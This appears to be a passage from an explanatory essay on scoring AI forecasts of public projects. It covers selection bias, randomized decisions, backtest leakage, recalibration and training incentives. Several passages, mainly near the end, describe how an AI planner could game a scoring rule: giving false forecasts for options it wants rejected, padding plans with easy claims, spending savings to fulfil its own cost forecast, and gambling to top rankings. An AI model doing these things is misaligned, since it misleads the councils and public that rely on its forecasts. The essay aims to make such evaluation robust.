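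The bias also grew as selection became stricter, although the chosen projects were still better on average than projects picked at random. The same planner will therefore look more optimistic if a council builds only the best-looking tenth of its options than if it builds half of them. An evaluator comparing two AIs should check that clients chose their plans under similar standards.

A planner can prevent part of this bias by shrinking each estimate towards the average for such plans, as *The optimizer's curse* recommends. The corrected estimate should then allow for the luck that makes some plans look good. Among all plans with a corrected estimate of £1.3bn, the average cost would be £1.3bn, and choosing plans by that estimate alone wouldn't change this.

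But councils also use information that the AI doesn't have, and this can hide overconfidence. Suppose an AI submits 100 plans and gives each a 70% chance of staying within budget, when only 50 of them would. Local engineers spot 30 of the 50 that would go over budget, and the councils reject those. Of the 70 plans that go ahead, 50 stay within budget, or 71%. The AI looks almost perfectly calibrated, although its figure was 20 percentage points too high for the plans it submitted.

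Scoring only adopted plans can also reward a false forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, explain that forecasts for the rejected options can't be tested, which makes some decisions more valuable to the forecaster than others. Suppose the AI believes that a tram has a 60% chance of cutting car traffic by a target amount and that new bus lanes have a 5% chance. The council will choose the option with the higher stated chance. If the AI is honest, the council builds the tram and the AI's expected Brier score is 0.24. If the AI gives the tram no chance, the council chooses the bus lanes, and the expected score improves to about 0.05 because the AI is almost certain that they will miss the target. Nobody tests its false forecast for the tram, because the tram is never built.

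Changing the scoring rule doesn't reliably fix this. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that when a decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, there may be no scoring rule that makes honest forecasting the best strategy.

A conditional forecast can be honest and accurate without measuring the plan's effect. "If the city builds the tram, it will carry 20 million trips" could be accurate because the city will build the tram only if the local economy is booming, and more people ride trams in a boom. The forecast would then score well, but a council that built the tram in a slump would get fewer trips than forecast. Because the decision to build depends on the economy, the forecast mixes the tram's effect with the economy's.

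### Choosing by lot and measuring effects

One solution is to make some decisions at random. If every option has a known chance of adoption, the evaluator can divide the score for the chosen option by that chance. Suppose the council takes the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. In the tram and bus-lane example, an honest AI then has an expected total of 0.29, compared with 0.65 for one whose forecast gives the tram no chance. The honest AI has the better score because either forecast might be tested.

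*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out a drawback, which is that the city must sometimes choose an option it expects to be worse. No council would risk £1bn on such an option to improve an AI's score. But the city could draw lots between two routes whose expected benefits differ by less than the uncertainty in either estimate. It would lose little, and the outcome would be a fair test of the forecast for the chosen route. However, this tests the AI only on close decisions, and it may be better or worse at judging obvious ones.

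Supporters and critics of futarchy, a proposal to let betting markets guide policy, have had a similar argument for years. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, notes that prices conditional on random decisions avoid the selection problem. A contributor to the discussion of *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* suggests rolling a 20-sided die so that only a small share of decisions are random. Another objects that this works only for people who agree to take part. The council could draw lots between its own routes, but it couldn't make a ministry award grants that way.

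Health and social programmes offer a better opportunity because an agency can often start them in some places before others. Suppose a region has twenty similar districts and enough nurses to begin home visits in ten. The agency picks the ten at random and starts the others a year later. The difference in hospital admissions between the two groups during that year measures the effect of the visits, including in places that might not have volunteered.

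The evaluator has to allow for error in the measured effect. If the AI forecast a 10% cut with an 80% range of 8% to 12%, and the comparison has a standard error of 2 percentage points, the measured cut should fall between about 7% and 13% four times in five. A measured cut of 7.5% would therefore not count as a miss, even though it is outside the AI's range, but a cut of 5% would. The rollout comparison also covers only the first year, and districts that know their turn is coming may change what they do in the meantime.

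A city can't choose a tram's route at random, so the evaluator can compare traffic in the tram's corridor with traffic in similar corridors elsewhere, selected before the line opens. That comparison is less reliable than one based on a lottery, but it tests the claimed effect more directly than counting passengers does.

### Results that arrive sooner

Interim milestones can shorten the wait for a cost outcome. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) followed 292 investments in Sweden's national transport plans from the first time each one appeared. Sweden rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan, so there is less selection bias in these figures than in those of most studies. Most of the cost growth came before construction. Costs rose by an average of 28% for projects that moved from early to late planning between two plans, compared with 7% from the go-ahead to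 the final cost.

If the tram follows that pattern, the estimate at the go-ahead will show most of its overrun years before the tram opens. The evaluator should ask the AI for a separate range for that estimate, because a range for the final cost also has to cover construction. But Eliasson mentions an Italian study in which the large overruns came during construction. An official estimate can also be too low for the same political reasons as the first one, so a milestone is better evidence if it involves a contractor's binding price.

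Linked short-term forecasts concern events that resolve within months and bear on the long-term claim. The AI gives the tram a 10% chance of costing more than £1.10bn. Suppose it also says that this chance would be 60% if the first major tender came in above its estimate. The chance of a high tender then can't be more than 0.10 / 0.60, or about 17%, because a higher figure would push the overall chance of exceeding £1.10bn above 10%. If tenders come in high for ten of twenty comparable plans for which the AI made the same claims, something in its reasoning is wrong, and the evaluator finds out before construction starts.

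Such tests are less informative about slow processes. An AI may forecast tenders well and still misjudge how many people will change their travel habits over five years. Its short-term record is most useful for judging claims that depend on the same events, such as contract prices and construction costs.

### Testing on past projects

Evaluators could get hundreds of outcomes almost immediately from the records of past projects. For example, they could give the AI the documents that existed when a city approved a tram in 2012, ask for a forecast, and compare it with the final accounts. This method risks leakage, because the AI may already have read how the project ended.

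*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways the answer can leak into a forecasting test. Restricting a web search by date often fails, since sites update pages without changing their dates. Search engines also rank old pages using later knowledge. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently returned the virology institute that became famous during the pandemic. A fixed archive of documents saved at the time is safer, provided nobody chose them based on what happened later.

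A model may also know about events after its official training cut-off. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cut-off of October 2023, but gave the date of a November 2023 meeting after researchers told it that its cut-off was later. It may have guessed, since reporters had already discussed a possible meeting. Paleka and colleagues recommend treating the model's release date as the safe limit, but warn that later changes to its built-in instructions can add newer facts.

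The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a test given in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster that knows it is 2025 and that the question has been resolved can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found shortcuts like this in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another. Similarly, if a test includes only finished tram lines, the AI can infer that no city abandoned its line. The evaluator should include abandoned projects and use only questions for which every possible answer would be known by now.

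A common check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cut-off. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison can't separate leakage from legitimate knowledge. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cut-offs, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which would count as a sign of leakage under this check. The difference arises because training data is more informative about the period just after the cut-off than about later events. Similar scores before and after the cut-off don't prove that a test is free of leakage, either.

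A little leakage has a large effect on the Brier score. Suppose a model without leaked information would give a 40% chance to an overrun that did happen, for a score of 0.36. If a partly memorized news story moves its forecast to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. The forecast has moved only halfway to the truth, but it has gained 75% of the improvement that full knowledge would bring, because the score squares the error. In Zhang and Stadie's model, leakage matters most for outcomes that were both surprising and widely reported. The best-known megaproject disasters fit that description, so obscure projects make better dossiers.

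Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to estimate the size of the problem. One looks for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cut-off, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. This needs many outcomes near one date, and few cities finish tram lines in any given month. The other compares the model with an older one that can't have seen any of the outcomes:

| Model | Brier score, projects before the new model's cut-off | Brier score, projects after it | Change |
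|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Older, clean model | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

In this invented example, the older model's error rises by 0.03 for reasons unrelated to leakage. The new model's error rises by 0.05 more than that. This difference is the estimated leakage, so the new model's adjusted score on the earlier projects is 0.17. The method assumes that both models' legitimate knowledge fades in the same way. If the older model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the leakage estimate will be too high.

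The methods worked on models in which the researchers had planted leaked information. In tests of leading models, they detected one clear sign of leakage at a cut-off and no significant leakage in five other models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. Past projects can therefore provide useful evidence, but an evaluator should report both the adjusted score and the assumption behind it.

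### Benchmarks for policy advice

Some published benchmarks for policy advice can't replace this work because they don't measure outcomes. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards et al., 2026) introduces PubRec-Bench, which contains 493 recommendations from 110 British and American reports on care homes, fostering and child protection. A model generates a recommendation from the evidence in a report. Experts then rate how fluent and coherent it is, how well it fits the evidence, how closely it matches the human recommendation, and whether an agency could act on it.

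GPT-4o, an older model, scored about 2.5 to 3 out of 3 on most of the rating scales, and the experts considered about 60% of its recommendations actionable when it worked without an example. These ratings are useful to someone who wants help with drafting. But nobody checked whether services that followed a recommendation improved, and the recommendations included no probabilities to score, so an AI that promised far too much in clear prose could do very well. Automated marking is also a problem, because two of the three models used as markers gave their own work higher scores.

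*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what an evaluator needs. It collects 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents on AI. Models predict whether a measure passes, which groups it affects, and whether it helps or harms each group. It compares the predictions with official records and with human coding of published evidence, and tests only on measures from 2024 onwards.

The results show why a benchmark needs a simple baseline. When one model was given information about earlier events, its forecasts of whether measures would pass were 89% accurate, averaged equally over measures that passed and measures that failed. A rule based only on where each measure came from reached 86%. Without the information about earlier events, the model scored 80%, worse than the rule.

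GPS-Bench doesn't score the stated probabilities, so it can't detect overconfidence. It also scores the direction of an effect but not its size. A forecast that a tram will cut traffic by 10% would count as correct even if traffic fell by 1%.

Le and colleagues also had trouble finding failures recent enough to rule out leakage. A bill passes on a particular day, but it counts as failed only when the legislature's term ends, up to two years later. They found only three such failures, so they left this test out of their main results and kept 68 forecasts to score after the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

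The same delay would distort a record of tram plans. If twenty lines are due in five years and the evaluator scores the finished ones after six, most of those will have opened on time or only slightly late, and the worst delays will be missing from the record. The evaluator should count an unfinished line as late once its due date has passed, even though nobody yet knows how late it will be.

### Correcting the forecasts

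With a long enough record, the evaluator can recalibrate a planner's new forecasts by correcting them for its past errors. If 70% of the planner's "90% likely" claims came true, the evaluator treats its next 90% forecast as 70%. Like a red team's general pessimism, this can improve calibration without showing which claims are weak.

The evaluator can widen ranges with conformal adjustment, which Epstein and colleagues applied to estimation puzzles. It reduced the models' average interval score by about 25% for 90% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges, so the gain in coverage outweighed the extra width.

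To allow for the skew in costs, the evaluator can correct each end of the range separately. Suppose the evaluator knows the final costs of 19 of the AI's past projects. The evaluator divides each final cost by the top of that project's stated range and sorts the ratios. If final costs should stay at or below the top of the range 90% of the time, the evaluator takes the 18th smallest ratio, because 90% of (19 + 1) is 18. If that ratio is 1.5, the top of the tram's range rises from £1.10bn to £1.65bn.

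Such a small record can't support extreme percentiles, because the same calculation for a 99% limit would need at least 99 past projects. Even an 80% range achieves 80% coverage only on average over many possible records. With 19 projects, the true coverage after the correction would typically be within about 9 percentage points of 80%. Coverage could also differ by project type, for example 90% for roads and 60% for trams, because the guarantee applies to the whole mixture of projects and not to each type.

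The new project is not another draw from the same group if the past projects went ahead when builders were short of work and the tram goes ahead during a construction boom. The same problem arises if the record contains only adopted plans and the council wants to judge one that most councils would reject.

The model that writes the plans also changes. If a newer model already puts the top of the tram's range at £1.60bn, multiplying by 1.5 would raise it to £2.40bn and correct the same fault twice. The evaluator can run the new model on the old dossiers, with precautions against leakage, to see whether the fault remains. It also helps to fit the correction to the older projects and test it on the most recent ones before applying it to a new plan.

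### When the planner trains on the score

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster can't affect which forecasts are scored or how events turn out. An AI trained to improve its score could learn to fill its plans with near-certain claims, such as that the council will meet next month, or to propose road repairs instead of trams because repair costs are easier to predict. The evaluator should therefore choose which claims are scored and compare the AI's score with that of a simple forecast for the same plans, such as one based on past projects.

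An AI that helps to run the project could also make its own forecast come true. If it predicted a cost of at least £0.95bn, it could spend savings that would have taken the total below that figure. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) cites research on scoring rules that avoid rewarding such harmful actions. A simpler precaution is to use one system to manage the budget and another to make the forecasts that the evaluator scores.

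The AI or its developer may also benefit when a client adopts the plan. Craig Boutilier shows that an expert with a stake in a decision usually has a reason to misreport, and proposes payments that offset the stake. The basic version of this scheme requires the decision maker to know how much the expert stands to gain, and a city may not know this about an AI company.

Ranking planners against each other can also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can improve its chance of coming first by making all its forecasts depend on the same uncertain outcome. Suppose twenty plans will all succeed if the economy grows and all fail if it doesn't, and growth has a 50% chance. A planner that gives every plan a 50% chance will score 0.25. One that gives them all 90% will score 0.01 if the economy grows and 0.81 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.41. The second planner is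 worse on average but wins half the time. A developer that kept only the top-ranked model after each round would therefore tend to keep models that gamble. Testing over several separate periods makes this less likely.

Training on outcomes can still help. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model to state its confidence at each step of a task and rewarded it based on the Brier score of that confidence against the final result. In simulated household tasks, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12, and the model completed about as many tasks as before. Most of the gain came from recognizing which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A planner with that limitation might learn that trams often go over budget without learning which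 tram plans are weak.

The reward in that experiment also included a small bonus for staying away from 0% and 100%, to keep the model from always choosing an extreme. The bonus makes the scoring rule slightly improper. With the weights used in one version, a model that estimated a 90% chance of success would maximize its expected reward by reporting 79%. A developer may have good reasons to train with such a bonus, but the evaluator should score the finished planner with the plain Brier score, on plans not used in its training.
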